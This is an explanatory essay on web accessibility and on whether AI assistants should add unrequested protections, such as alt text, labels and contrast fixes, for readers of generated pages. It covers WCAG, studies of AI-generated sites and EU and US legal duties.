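# When AI assistants should add unrequested protections for the readers of their output

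## Authors, readers and web accessibility

People ask AI assistants for web pages, documents, slides and images, then pass them on to others. To use what they receive, recipients with disabilities may need features that the request did not mention, such as a written description of each photograph. Web accessibility is the practice of building those features into web pages. It has an international standard, yearly measurements and decades of research, so it is a good test case for what, if anything, an assistant should do for people who will use its output but did not request it.

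Suppose a baker types "make me a page for my bakery" and attaches a photo of the chalkboard that lists the prices. The assistant returns a page with the photo at the top, opening hours in caramel-coloured text on white, and a form for ordering cakes. The baker checks it on a laptop, likes it and publishes it. A blind customer, a customer with low vision and a customer who controls the computer by voice all have trouble using the page, and most of the causes are in code that the baker never looks at. Be My Eyes' *10 Common Digital Accessibility Barriers for Blind and Low Vision Users* (2026), a blind person's first-hand account on the site of an app for blind people, describes pages that load, look consistent and work with a mouse, but whose buttons may all have the same name in a screen reader.

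### What the three customers need from the code

The blind customer uses a screen reader, which is software that turns what is on a screen into speech or braille. Common ones are JAWS, NVDA and VoiceOver. A screen-reader user rarely wants to hear a page from top to bottom. As WebAIM, an American accessibility organisation, explains, users can jump from heading to heading, provided the page has headings. Large bold type only looks like one. The code has to mark it:

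`<h2>Cakes to order</h2>`

Next comes the chalkboard. To the screen reader a photo is a block of pixels, and the prices in it don't exist unless someone has written them into the image's alt text:

`<img src="board.jpg" alt="Prices: sourdough £4, rye £4.50, croissant £2">`

Good alt text depends on why the image is there. *Understanding SC 1.1.1 Non-text Content (Level A)*, from the web standards body W3C (World Wide Web Consortium), gives the requirement as a text alternative that "serves the equivalent purpose". One of its examples is a picture of the globe. The alt text should be "International Travel" on a travel site, where the picture links to a section on foreign trips, and "International Campuses" on a university site. If the baker's page also lists the prices in ordinary text, a few words will do for the chalkboard. Any description of a decorative swirl in the corner would be a distraction,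 so the image should have an empty attribute, `alt=""`, which makes the screen reader skip it.

Then the customer reaches the order form. A sighted visitor sees the words "Pick-up date" next to a box and connects the two. Software needs the connection in the code:

`<label for="pickup">Pick-up date</label> <input type="date" id="pickup">`

Without a proper label, a customer using a screen reader may hear that there is a field to fill in but not what belongs there. WebAIM (2025), in its annual scan of the home pages of the top million websites, found that 34.2% of form inputs had no proper label.

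The customer with low vision might not use any special software. This person needs darker text, and the caramel text is far too pale, as the calculation below shows.

The third customer might resemble the man in W3C's *Ade, reporter with limited use of his arms*, an illustrative profile of someone who can use a keyboard or pointer but tires if he does so for long. To press a button by voice, a person says "Click" and then the words on the button, as TetraLogical's *Browsing with speech recognition* (2021) explains. W3C's *Speech Recognition* names keyboard compatibility as the basis for this kind of control, so the first thing to get right is a button that works without a mouse:

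`<button type="submit">Send order</button>`

Browsers let people reach an HTML `<button>` with the Tab key and press it with Enter. A developer can also write `<div onclick="sendOrder()">Send order</div>` and style it to look the same. It responds to a mouse click, but the Tab key skips it, and speech software may not treat it as a control at all.

Some controls need more than plain HTML. ARIA is a set of HTML attributes that give assistive software the name and role of an element. A button that shows only a cross has no words for a screen reader to speak or for a voice user to say, and ARIA can supply them:

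`<button aria-label="Close menu">×</button>`

ARIA can also make a page less accessible. A control has a single accessible name, the text software uses to identify it, and an `aria-label` overrides whatever words are visible. Suppose the assistant tries to help the blind customer by writing `<button aria-label="Submit cake request">Send order</button>`. The screen reader speaks a clear description, but when the voice customer reads the button and says "Click Send order", nothing happens, because no control has that name. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.5.3 Label in Name (Level A)* describes this failure and advises avoiding `aria-label`, or at least using it carefully, where a visible label already exists. In the million-page scan, home pages with ARIA averaged 57 detected errors and those without it 27. WebAIM cautions that pages with ARIA are also more complex, so the attributes didn't necessarily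 cause the errors.

### Authors, artifacts and protections

The baker is the *author*, the person who asks the assistant for something and decides whether to publish it. The page is the *artifact*, which can be anything the assistant produces for others to use, including a document, an image or a program. The customers are *downstream readers*, people who later read or use the artifact but took no part in the conversation that produced it. *Author intent* is what the author wants the artifact to do and say, including requirements left unstated. For example, the baker presumably wants people to be able to order cakes, even though the baker didn't ask for that.

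An *unrequested protection* is a feature that serves downstream readers and that the author neither asked for nor ruled out. If the baker had written "keep the caramel text, it's our colour", darker text would not count as one, because the baker would have ruled it out.

An assistant that finds the chalkboard photo without alt text can respond in several ways. With *silent repair*, it adds or corrects the protection without telling the author. With *disclosed repair*, it makes the same change and tells the author, who can undo it. *Prompting* means asking the author for information, reminding them of a step, or offering a draft for approval. *Refusal* means withholding all or part of the artifact until the protection is present.

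The gaps in the bakery page need different kinds of changes. Connecting a label to its field changes nothing the baker can see and needs no facts from the baker. Darkening the text changes how the page looks, which the baker may care about. Writing the alt text means stating prices in the baker's name, so if the assistant misreads a smudged 4 as a 9, blind customers get a wrong price and the baker will probably never notice.

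### How WCAG is organised

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) are the written standard for web accessibility. According to W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview*, the current version, 2.2, dates from October 2023 and is also an ISO standard. It has 13 guidelines grouped under four principles (content should be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust). Each guideline has testable *success criteria*, which alone determine whether a page conforms. New versions add criteria and, with one exception, keep the old ones. A companion standard, the Authoring Tool Accessibility Guidelines (ATAG), covers software for making web content.

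Every success criterion has a level: A, AA or AAA. Alt text, keyboard operation and the match between a button's visible words and its name are all Level A. The basic contrast requirement is AA, and a stricter version is AAA. The levels reflect more than the harm to readers. The accessibility consultant Eric, in *WCAG's A and AA distinction is mostly academic*, paraphrases the considerations behind them: whether a criterion is essential for access, whether every site can achieve it, how easy the problem is to learn about and fix, whether meeting it changes the design, and whether people can work around the problem. So a criterion can have a higher level partly because it is harder for designers to meet.

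AA is the usual target. The UK Department for Education describes it as the level often considered standard, and notes that some content may not be able to meet every AAA criterion. The department calls a site fully compliant only if every page meets all the A and AA criteria. WCAG gives no partial credit either, so one field without a label makes the bakery page fail, however good the rest of it is. W3C's *Challenges with Accessibility Guidelines Conformance and Testing, and Approaches for Mitigating Them* (2020), a working draft, acknowledges that large sites struggle with this. People do say that a site "substantially conforms", but the draft notes that W3C has no definition of the phrase.

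### The contrast formula

Contrast is the part of WCAG that comes closest to arithmetic. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* defines the contrast ratio of two colours as

(L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

L1 is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker. Relative luminance runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, so the ratio runs from 1:1 to 21:1. The 0.05 allows for ambient light falling on the screen. Normal text needs a ratio of at least 4.5:1, and large text (at least 18 point, or 14 point bold) needs at least 3:1.

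To get the luminance of a colour, divide its red, green and blue values by 255. Then convert each result c to ((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4, which undoes the uneven way in which screens encode brightness. (Very dark values, at or below 0.04045, are simply divided by 12.92.) The luminance is the weighted sum

L = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B

The baker's caramel is #CC9966, which is red 204, green 153 and blue 102. Dividing each value by 255 gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and converting these to linear values gives about 0.604, 0.319 and 0.133. Their weighted sum, the color's luminance, is 0.366. White has a luminance of 1, so adding 0.05 to each luminance gives a contrast ratio of 1.05 / 0.416, or about 2.5:1, which is too low even for a headline. A darker brown, #996633, has a ratio of about 4.9:1 and passes.

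The 4.5:1 threshold is derived from older display standards, which recommend at least 3:1 for people with ordinary vision. Visual acuity of 20/40, which W3C reports as typical of people around 80, is associated with a loss of contrast sensitivity of roughly 1.5 times, and 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. The same reasoning for 20/80 vision gives the AAA threshold of 7:1. Ratios can't be rounded up, so 4.499:1 fails. Logos are exempt, but ordinary text in brand colours is not, so the caramel opening hours would fail even if caramel were the brand colour.

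### What automated checkers can and cannot detect

Because the criteria are testable, software can do some of the testing. An automated checker reads a page's code and lists likely failures. HTML5 Accessibility's *mind the WCAG automation gap* (2025) goes through the Level A and AA criteria one at a time and separates what such a tool can find from what it can't. For the bakery page, the entries that matter most are these:

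| Criterion | Within a checker's reach | Beyond it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-text content (1.1.1, A) | Images with no alt attribute | Whether the alt text conveys the image's purpose |
| Contrast (1.4.3, AA) | The ratio between plain colours | Text over photos and gradients |
| Keyboard (2.1.1, A) | Which elements can take keyboard focus | Whether a person can use the whole page by keyboard |
| Label in name (2.5.3, A) | Names that lack the visible words | Whether a mismatch confuses anyone |
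| Labels or instructions (3.3.2, A) | Fields with no label | Whether the label makes sense |

HTML5 Accessibility rates six of the 55 criteria on the list as automatically testable and the other 49 as partly so. The count is rough because, according to a disclaimer on the post, it was partly produced by automation, and even the six "automatic" entries have exceptions.

For the partly testable criteria, a checker can confirm that something is present but not that it is correct. In an example from W3C's 2020 draft, an image has the alt text "red, white, and blue bird". A checker finds no fault with this, but a person sees that the image is the American Airlines logo and that the alt text should name the airline. An AI model that can look at images could now catch that mistake, but it would still have to guess why the author included the image. The testing specialist Groves says in *automated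 web accessibility testing tools are not judges* that no tool can be certain whether a page passes even criterion 1.1.1, which covers alt text.

Adding an empty alt attribute is the easiest way to clear the error from a checker's report, but it can be worse for a blind customer than having no attribute at all. If the photo of the baker's chalkboard has `alt=""`, a checker will normally treat the image as deliberately marked decorative; WebAIM's scan, for example, doesn't count it as missing alt text. Screen readers then skip the photo, and the customer never learns that the page had prices on it. When the attribute is absent, many screen readers at least announce an image or read out a file name, so the customer knows something is there.

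Checker results are still useful as a lower bound on failures. Ott reports in *this still not for everyone* that WebAIM's 2026 scan of a million home pages detected at least one failure on 95.9% of them. The average was 56.1 errors per page, up from 51 a year earlier. Six kinds of error, including low contrast, missing alt text and missing labels, made up 96% of the total. The share of pages that fail WCAG when a person checks them too must be at least 95.9%. Likewise, any failure rate that a checker produces for pages written by AI is a minimum.

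## How accessible AI output is when nobody asks

For *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents build 90 websites and checked them for accessibility faults to find out what website authors get by default. A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes files, runs commands and tests its own work until the job is done. Vibe coding means making software by describing it in ordinary language, often without reading the code, which is roughly how the baker made the bakery page.

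### Ninety websites

The three projects were a course catalogue for an educational platform, a meal planner, and a travel journal with charts of the trip's expenses. Each had a fixed prompt and a set of data files. The prompts described features, such as a "persistent material-viewing area" on the right of the course page, and left the implementation to the agent.

The researchers tried 22 combinations of agent, model and reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model deliberates. The agents were OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, and the models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max. Four combinations ran three times on each project and the rest ran once, producing 30 sites per project.

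Many faults appear only after someone opens a menu or fills in a form, so the team wrote scripts that used each site as a visitor would, for example by creating a recipe and adding it to the week's plan, and took snapshots along the way. The team ran three automated checkers (axe-core, IBM's Equal Access checker and QualWeb) on the snapshots and merged their reports. A single checker would have missed more faults. In a GOV.UK comparison cited by HTTP Archive, a web-crawling project, every popular tool detected less than half of the errors.

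None of the 90 sites was fully accessible.

| Project | Mean score out of 100 | Faulty elements per site: mean (range) | WCAG criteria failed per site: mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Course catalogue | 88.95 | 61.37 (2–178) | 4.43 |
| Meal planner | 86.17 | 144.53 (15–425) | 3.67 |
| Travel journal | 89.87 | 35.40 (4–80) | 2.73 |
| All 90 sites | 88.33 | 80.43 (2–425) | 3.61 |

Even so, 80 of the 90 sites passed every functional test, and sites that worked better were no more accessible. An author who clicks through the result on a laptop, as the baker did, would usually find nothing wrong.

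### Why a site with 80 faults can score 88

A mean score of 88.33 sounds respectable, and an average of 80.43 faulty elements doesn't. Both describe the same sites. The score is

100(1 − (VP + CB) / 2)

Violation prevalence (VP) is the number of faulty elements divided by the number of elements on the site. Criterion breadth (CB) is the number of WCAG criteria the site fails divided by the number the checkers cover.

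A hypothetical site has 580 elements, 80 of them faulty, and fails 4 of 40 criteria. (The averages that Huq and colleagues report imply that their checkers cover about 40.) VP is 80/580, or 0.138, and CB is 4/40, or 0.10, so the score is 100(1 − 0.238/2), or 88.1. The 80 faults lower the score by only about 12 points because they are a small share of a large site and of only a few kinds. If all 580 elements failed on those same four criteria, the site would still score 45.

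The formula also gives a higher score when harmless elements are added. Adding 580 of them to the example raises its score to 91.6, though every barrier is still there. WebAIM warns against relying on error density for this reason. The score is useful for comparing two versions of the same project, but it is a poor grade for a single site. A score of 88 doesn't mean that 88% of disabled visitors could use the site.

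### What was wrong with the sites

All 90 sites had text with too little contrast, with about 63 low-contrast elements per site. These made up 78% of all faulty elements. The same faint colour often appeared in secondary text, table cells, navigation tabs and buttons, so Huq and colleagues suspect that a single colour setting often caused dozens of faults. If so, changing that setting would fix most of them at once.

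The other faults depended on what the site contained. In 18 of the 30 catalogues, keyboard users couldn't reach at least one scrolling area. In 27 of the 30 meal planners, form fields lacked reliable names or labels, and 25 of the 30 travel journals had charts or graphics that assistive software couldn't interpret properly. On 36 sites, a control's accessible name didn't match its visible words. For example, one catalogue had a button with the visible text "EpochHistory, in context" and the accessible name "Go to course catalog". This is the same mistake as the `aria-label` on the baker's order button, and the name was probably also added to help screen-reader users.

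Three blind testers tried one of these sites from each project. Although the sites came from the top-scoring quarter, every tester ran into problems on every site: 10, 7 and 5 on the meal planner, 4, 2 and 3 on the catalogue, and 2, 2 and 3 on the travel journal. The checkers found 15, 6 and 25 faulty elements on those sites, respectively. The travel journal had the most detected faults but the fewest reported problems in total, probably because many of its faults were faint text, which doesn't affect someone listening to a screen reader. Nobody with low vision took part, so the study offers no first-hand evidence about faint text, the one fault that every site had.

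### What the agents checked

None of the 90 runs included an action that tested accessibility, although the agents did test their work. An average run had 79 actions, 38 of them in the final testing phase.

The researchers could read summaries of the model's reasoning for 81 runs. Accessibility came up at least once in 39 of them, mostly in connection with ARIA names, page structure, alt text or keyboard access. Those 39 runs scored about a point above average, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

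The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent. Across 36 sites that paired every agent with every model, Sonnet averaged 92.85, DeepSeek 90.20, Qwen 89.19 and GPT 84.77, while changing the agent moved the average by about one point. Reasoning effort had no statistically significant effect, with averages of 89.47 at high effort, 88.44 at medium and 88.06 at low. But that comparison used only 27 sites, and scores are noisy. Across three runs of the same combination, the best and worst scores differed by 6.6 points on average. The comparison could easily have missed a small benefit from extra effort, but probably not a large one.

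### A benchmark of 37 models

The GAAD Foundation runs a benchmark called the AI Model Accessibility Checker (AIMAC). Each of 37 models builds one web page in each of 28 categories, with no accessibility guidance in the prompt, and the testing tool axe-core counts the accessibility violations.

The result is a "debt", where zero is best. A critical fault, such as a form field with no label, costs 5 points, and a serious one, such as low contrast, costs 2. Repeats of the same fault on a page cost progressively less:

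points = weight × (1 + k × log₂ N)

N is the number of repeats and k is 0.33 for contrast. The penalty for a hundred pieces of faint text is therefore 2 × (1 + 0.33 × 6.64), or 6.4 points, not much more than for a single missing label. In Huq and colleagues' score, by comparison, every faulty element counts the same. A model's final score is its median across the 28 pages.

GPT 5.2 Pro has the lowest debt on the leaderboard at 2.77, about as much as two or three pieces of faint text would add. GPT 5.2 Codex follows at 3.05, for a fiftieth of the price. Gemini 3 Pro Preview is last at 10.65, and its pages contained 47 links without names and 29 unlabelled form controls. Price and size are poor predictors of a model's debt. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked 25th, well behind the much cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11th place.

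OpenAI's models lead this ranking, but in Huq and colleagues' experiment the GPT model came last and Anthropic's came first. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different model versions, tasks (single pages against whole sites) and scoring. Still, an author can't assume that a brand that did well on one test will produce accessible pages in general.

The leaderboard's last logged update was on 19 January 2026, which is old for this field. The page for one AIMAC category lists some later models. GPT 5.3 Codex has a debt of 0.00 there, so a model can produce a page on which axe-core finds no critical or serious fault without anyone asking for accessibility. Qwen3.5 397B has 17.85, about twice the figure for the older Qwen3 Max. These results cover only one type of page, so they are weak evidence about either model overall, but they suggest that newer models don't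 always produce more accessible pages.

### Comparison with human-written code

Human-written pages set a low standard for accessibility, with 56.1 errors per home page in WebAIM's 2026 scan. The share of home pages with a detectable failure fell every year from 2020 to 2025, from 98.1% to 94.8%, according to the series that Ott gives, and then rose to 95.9%. AI-written code may well have contributed to the rise, but a scan of finished pages doesn't show who or what wrote them, so the million home pages can no longer be treated as a purely human baseline.

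These numbers can't be reliably compared with the AI results. The checkers differ, the teams count elements differently, and a new page made from one prompt is probably simpler than a popular home page, which had 1,257 elements on average in 2025. Two comparisons even give opposite results. In the 90-site experiment about 14% of elements were faulty, while WebAIM found errors on 4.1% of home-page elements in 2025, which makes AI look more than three times as bad. But the models on the AIMAC leaderboard averaged 385 violations over 28 pages, or about 14 a page. That is a quarter of the 56 per home page, which makes AI look four times as good.

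A fair comparison needs the same page built by both people and a model. Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Human or LLM?*, using ten open-source web projects, including the sites for Django and Flutter. They had a model summarise each block of the human-written interface code, then had a separate instance of the model rewrite the code from the summaries without seeing the original. Two of the researchers confirmed that the rebuilt pages kept the same layout and content. The team measured what share of the elements that could have an accessibility violation did have one.

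The AI versions were somewhat more accessible than the human code. On IBM's checker, the human code had a fault rate of 0.425, against 0.347 for GPT-4o and 0.348 for Qwen2.5-Coder. On QualWeb, the rates were 0.125 for the human code, 0.105 for GPT-4o and 0.113 for Qwen2.5-Coder. GPT-4o had roughly half the contrast faults of the human code and over 70% fewer alt text faults, but both models did worse than the human developers on ARIA.

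The results behind the average varied a lot by project. On IBM's checker, GPT-4o beat the human code on only six of the ten projects, and two of those, Flutter and Foundation, account for over four-fifths of its advantage. Human developers did clearly better on Bootstrap (0.108, against 0.153 and 0.323 for the models). The models were also working from descriptions of pages that people had already designed, which is an easier job than the one the baker's assistant faced, and both models are now old. The experiment does show that AI code needn't be less accessible than what people were already publishing.

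To check whether the models had simply memorised these well-known projects, Suh and colleagues repeated the exercise on two projects newer than the models' training data. The AI code again had the lower rates, 0.147 and 0.155 against 0.225. This suggests that memorisation doesn't explain the earlier result, but the test used a more elaborate method, with feedback on accessibility faults, so it doesn't fully settle whether the same is true of code that a model writes without any mention of accessibility.

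### When the prompt asks for accessibility

One would expect a request for accessible code to help. Suh and colleagues tried several versions, with these results on IBM's checker (lower is better, and the human code scored 0.425):

| What the model received | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-Coder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No mention of accessibility | 0.347 | 0.348 |
| An instruction to follow WCAG and avoid violations | 0.386 | 0.372 |
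| The instruction plus rules, with right and wrong examples | 0.449 | 0.444 |
| The instruction, then a request to review its own code | 0.381 | 0.423 |
| A report of specific faults to fix, for up to three rounds | 0.292 | 0.300 |

All three ways of asking for accessibility in advance did worse than not asking. The pattern on QualWeb was similar but weaker, with one marginal exception. Suh and colleagues think general instructions led the models to add accessibility attributes where they didn't belong, and that these attributes clashed with the surrounding code.

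For the simple instruction, this finding is weaker than it looks. GPT-4o's rate on the Flutter site rose from 0.170 to 0.630 when the prompt mentioned WCAG. Without that site, the instruction helps very slightly. The same is true of Qwen2.5-Coder without Bootstrap. So a plain request seems to have made little difference most of the time, but occasionally made the results much worse. The long list of rules with examples looks harmful more generally.

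The method in the last row starts with code written without any accessibility instruction. A second model then lists specific faults, using a checker's rules and the colours and sizes that apply to each element, and the first model fixes only those. Without the colours and sizes, the violation rate rose by 15%, which makes sense because calculating a contrast ratio requires both colours. The feedback helped less on QualWeb, where GPT-4o did slightly worse with it than without it.

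Guriţă and Vatavu (2025), in *When LLM-Generated Code Perpetuates User Interface Accessibility Barriers*, got a more encouraging result from a more specific request. They asked GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku for the home page of a banking app, ten times each, then asked again with detailed requirements, including resizable text, contrast of 4.5:1, proper headings, labelled form controls and touch targets of at least 44 by 44 pixels. An automated checker found similar numbers of failures either way, but the detailed request led to more things done right, such as a visible marker on the control with keyboard focus. The expert reviewers also saw improvement, although keyboard navigation remained a problem.

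These are small experiments with old models, and their results differ on how much asking for accessibility helps. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (Aljedaani and Mollik, 2026) reviewed 33 studies and found that evaluation methods vary widely and often don't involve disabled people, so the wider literature doesn't resolve the difference. With current agents, Huq and colleagues raised scores by adding accessibility instructions and tools, but again no site was fully accessible.

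### Are models copying an inaccessible web?

A common explanation is that models write inaccessible pages because they learned from inaccessible pages. Gustafson makes this argument about coding models in *Identifying Accessibility Data Gaps in CodeGen Models*. Guriţă and Vatavu see signs of it in their banking pages, which shared blue colour schemes, similar layouts, hard-to-read text and small touch targets.

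Low contrast is common on both human and AI-made pages. It is the most common fault on human home pages (79.1% of them in WebAIM's 2025 scan), makes up 82.8% of the violations in AIMAC, and appeared on every site that Huq and colleagues tested.

Other errors fit less well with the idea that models reproduce the average web page, since they should then reproduce its mix of faults too. Missing alt text is the second most common error in WebAIM's list, on 55.5% of home pages, but isn't among the six most common in AIMAC. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the models made fewer alt text and contrast errors than the human developers but more ARIA errors. Perhaps models also learn from tutorials and documentation, where images tend to have alt text, but that is a guess.

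Copying alone also doesn't easily explain the differences between models. The large developers presumably all train on much the same public web, yet the highest debt on the AIMAC leaderboard is nearly four times the lowest, and two models from the same company can score very differently. A likely cause is the later stages of training, in which developers reward some outputs over others. The GAAD Foundation suggests that models face a trade-off between beauty and accessibility as they get better at visual design, and notes that Anthropic's design instructions for Claude barely mention accessibility. That would fit Claude Opus 4.5's poor result, though one leaderboard is weak evidence for it.

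Copying from training data explains even less about the testing phase. The agents in the 90-site experiment spent nearly half of their actions checking that their sites worked, but models with some knowledge of ARIA and keyboard access never ran an accessibility checker. More accessible training data might improve their first drafts, but it wouldn't necessarily make them look for the remaining faults. Huq and colleagues recommend that agents treat accessibility as a requirement for a finished site.

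## What an author's silence about accessibility means

Huq and colleagues' recommendation is based on the assumption that people who ask for a website want an accessible one even if they don't mention it. The baker asked for a page and mentioned neither alt text nor contrast. An assistant that misreads this silence can leave out something the baker would gladly have given customers, or change something the baker had already decided.

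### Why the baker might not mention alt text

There are four possible reasons an author didn't ask for accessibility. They are easiest to tell apart when the baker finds out that the chalkboard photo has no description.

| What happened | The baker's likely reaction | Other evidence for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never thought of it | "What's alt text?" | The baker has never made a website before |
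| Took it for granted | "I assumed you'd do that" | Images elsewhere on the site have good descriptions, or a house style guide requires them |
| Weighed it and left it out | "I know, the prices are in the text underneath" | A comment in the code, or an earlier conversation about it |
| Ruled it out in words | "I told you not to" | The instruction itself |

An author who rules out accessibility features has stated a preference. But bakers who don't mention accessibility, whatever their reasons, would all type the same prompt, "make me a page for my bakery", and an assistant can't tell them apart without other evidence.

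If a baker's older web pages lack alt text, that is only weak evidence that the baker prefers to do without it. More than half of popular home pages have images without alt text, and hardly anyone prefers them that way. Good descriptions on the older pages would be much stronger evidence that the baker wants alt text, because someone had to write them.

What an author's silence means also depends on the kind of protection. Connecting a form label to its field takes one attribute and doesn't change how the page looks, so it's hard to think of a reason for leaving it out. An author who doesn't mention labels has almost never decided against connecting them. An author who doesn't mention colours may still have chosen them deliberately, since people pick colours by eye and sometimes argue about them for weeks.

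### Sixteen developers who didn't ask

*CodeA11y* (Mowar, Peng and colleagues, 2025) observed 16 developers working on the code of two real websites, Kubernetes and BBC News. Each developer had two tasks per site and could use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, on only one of the sites. The researchers chose tasks from real requests in the two projects that a developer couldn't complete properly without attending to accessibility, but the instructions never mentioned it. The tasks were to make a button more visible, add a sign-up form, add a section of linked "Top Stories" and improve an image for search engines. Participants believed the study was about the usability of AI programming tools.

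None of the 16 asked Copilot for accessibility. Fourteen were unfamiliar with WCAG, so most of them probably never thought of accessibility. The other two knew the guidelines but had never applied them.

The researchers graded the finished code by hand, from 0 (unacceptable) to 2 (good). An earlier report on the same study, by Mowar, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Tab to Autocomplete*, gives the averages:

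| Task | Without Copilot | With Copilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alt text | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Button contrast | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Form labels and keyboard use | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Link descriptions | 1.75 | 1.75 |

Copilot made no statistically significant difference. Eight people did each task with it and eight without, so the comparison could only have detected a large effect. On alt text, one group scored four points in total and the other scored two, a gap that one good result could account for.

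The image task shows that people can ask for a protection without thinking of the readers it protects. One participant wanted to "label the images or add relevant image descriptors". Copilot supplied an `alt` attribute and a reminder to replace the placeholder with a real description. Participants who got advice like this often pasted the code and ignored the advice, which left images with empty alt attributes even though the participants had, in effect, asked for alt text.

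Some participants also deleted the `<label>` tags, which Mowar and colleagues attribute to limited awareness of what the tags do. Someone reading the code's history later might reasonably mistake the deletion for a considered choice. So an assistant should be careful about inferring a decision, even when the author has removed something.

A study of 16 people offers limited support for a general claim. Even if one developer in six normally asks for accessibility, a random sample of 16 would have about a 5% chance of including none of them. This sample also wasn't random. The participants were 22 to 29 years old, nearly all of them students and most from one university. They worked on someone else's website for up to 90 minutes, and they presumably knew that no reader would see the result. A developer at a bank might not mention accessibility because the bank's own accessibility team checks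 everything anyway, and a study of students would not include that developer.

The survey that followed the tasks measured how much participants knew about accessibility, but not why they left it out. The study is good evidence that silence is common among capable programmers and that ignorance explains a lot of it. It doesn't show what proportion of authors forgot about accessibility, assumed it would be handled, or decided to leave it out. People like the baker, who don't write code, are probably even more likely never to have thought of it.

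### Who has a legal duty to publish accessible pages

Some authors are legally required to publish accessible pages, whether or not they have thought about accessibility. In the European Union, the European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025 to certain consumer services, including online shops, consumer banking, e-books, telecommunications and the websites and apps of passenger transport companies. The Act defines an online shop as a service that people use at a distance "with a view to concluding a consumer contract", so the cake-order form would probably qualify.

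Size matters as well, because the Act exempts service businesses with fewer than 10 people and either an annual turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €2 million. If the bakery were in Dublin and had six staff, its owner could publish the inaccessible page without breaching the Act. The owner of a Dublin chain with 40 staff could not, even if both had typed the same prompt.

The duty falls on the service provider, meaning whoever offers the service to consumers. The provider must design the service to meet the requirements, explain publicly how it meets them, correct any failures and report them to the national authorities. The Act exempts third-party content that the provider does not fund, develop or control. A bakery controls a page that it orders from an assistant and publishes itself. Website-building software isn't on the Act's list of products, so the company behind the assistant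 doesn't take over the bakery's duty.

In practice, providers show that they comply by meeting a European standard, EN 301 549, which incorporates WCAG. The legal reference is still WCAG 2.1. The Irish National Disability Authority (2026) explains that the standard's new text has no legal force until the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which the authority expects on 16 December. Wilson (2026), in *EAA*, writes that the required version changed to WCAG 2.2 in September 2026, but that is when the new text was published.

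Courts have begun to apply the Act. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, describes a ruling of 4 June 2026 in which a court in Caen found that the French retailer Carrefour's grocery site and app broke the rules. Carrefour's own audit had put them at 71.21% conformity, and the remaining faults included missing alt text, poor contrast and badly labelled links. The company argued that the test should be whether disabled people could actually use the service. The court disagreed and required an assessment of every criterion, because a shopping site "cannot be merely a little accessible". It gave Carrefour until December to comply, with a penalty of €500 for each day after that. The judges refused to suspend the site in the meantime because that would have shut out every other customer too.

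The penalty comes to about €180,000 a year, which is small for a supermarket chain, though the order itself might concern it more. The ruling is also interim, and another French court, in Lille, dismissed a claim against the retailer Auchan in May. The court agreed that Auchan's shopping site was inaccessible but dismissed the claim because it applied an older French rule that covers only companies with a turnover above €250 million. Wilson reports that the complainants have appealed. Taylor Wessing notes that in Germany, consumers, disability associations and even competitors can bring claims.

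The US rule under Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires state and local governments' web pages and apps to meet WCAG 2.1 AA, whether they provide them directly or through contractors. A town is therefore responsible for a page that its supplier made with an AI assistant. Larger bodies were due to comply from 24 April 2026, but four days earlier the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gave all bodies another year. The deadline is now 26 April 2027 for bodies that serve 50,000 people or more, and 26 April 2028 for smaller ones and special districts. In November, *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement* (Sims, 2026) still treated the extended deadline as in force.

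The dates could move again, because the department is considering changes to the substance of the rule. Meanwhile, public bodies still have their existing duties under the ADA, and private individuals can sue to enforce them. The department delayed the dates partly because public bodies had been using generative AI to produce large amounts of content that might be inaccessible, and it worried that they would be sued over that content.

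An American bakery has no equivalent rule to follow. The Department of Justice began work on web accessibility rules for both governments and businesses in 2010, withdrew them in 2017, and has since completed only the rules for governments.

### Whether a legal duty is part of the request

People who hire an accountant expect the accountant to know tax law, so they don't ask for a tax return that complies with it. Similarly, someone who asks for an online shop presumably wants one that's legal to run. If so, it doesn't much matter whether the owner of the 40-person chain took accessibility for granted or had never heard of it. A page that doesn't satisfy the Act is a poor answer to the owner's request.

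The argument extends to professional standards. Mowar and colleagues chose their tasks on the assumption that a form without labels is unfinished, whether or not anyone mentioned labels. Most working web developers would at least agree that a form that doesn't submit is unfinished, even if nobody mentioned submitting.

This argument is useful because it relies only on the author's own interests, not on any view about what an assistant owes a blind customer. That is also its main weakness. The six-person bakery's blind customers can't read the chalkboard either, but because the bakery is exempt, the argument gives the assistant no reason to help them. The law takes account of what a business can afford, so it is an unreliable guide to what readers need.

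An assistant rarely knows whether a business has a legal duty to make its page accessible, which can depend on where its customers live, how many people it employs, what it earns and what it sells. Adding proper labels does little harm to a bakery that is exempt, but leaving them out could land a business that isn't exempt in court. An assistant can therefore reasonably act as though the duty applies when a protection is easy to add and doesn't change how the page looks.

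For expensive or visible protections, the law leaves some of the decision to the publisher. Under the European Accessibility Act, a requirement doesn't apply if meeting it would fundamentally alter the nature of the service or impose a disproportionate burden. The business has to make that assessment itself and, unless it is very small, keep a record of it for five years. An assistant can't do this on the business's behalf without telling anyone. The business also needs to know what is on its pages to explain publicly how the service meets the requirements. The legal argument therefore supports adding protections openly much better than adding them in secret.

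### The case for doing only what the author asked

A developer who asks for a darker button and gets changes to nine files has a legitimate complaint, because someone now has to read every change, check whether any of them breaks something, and take responsibility for them later.

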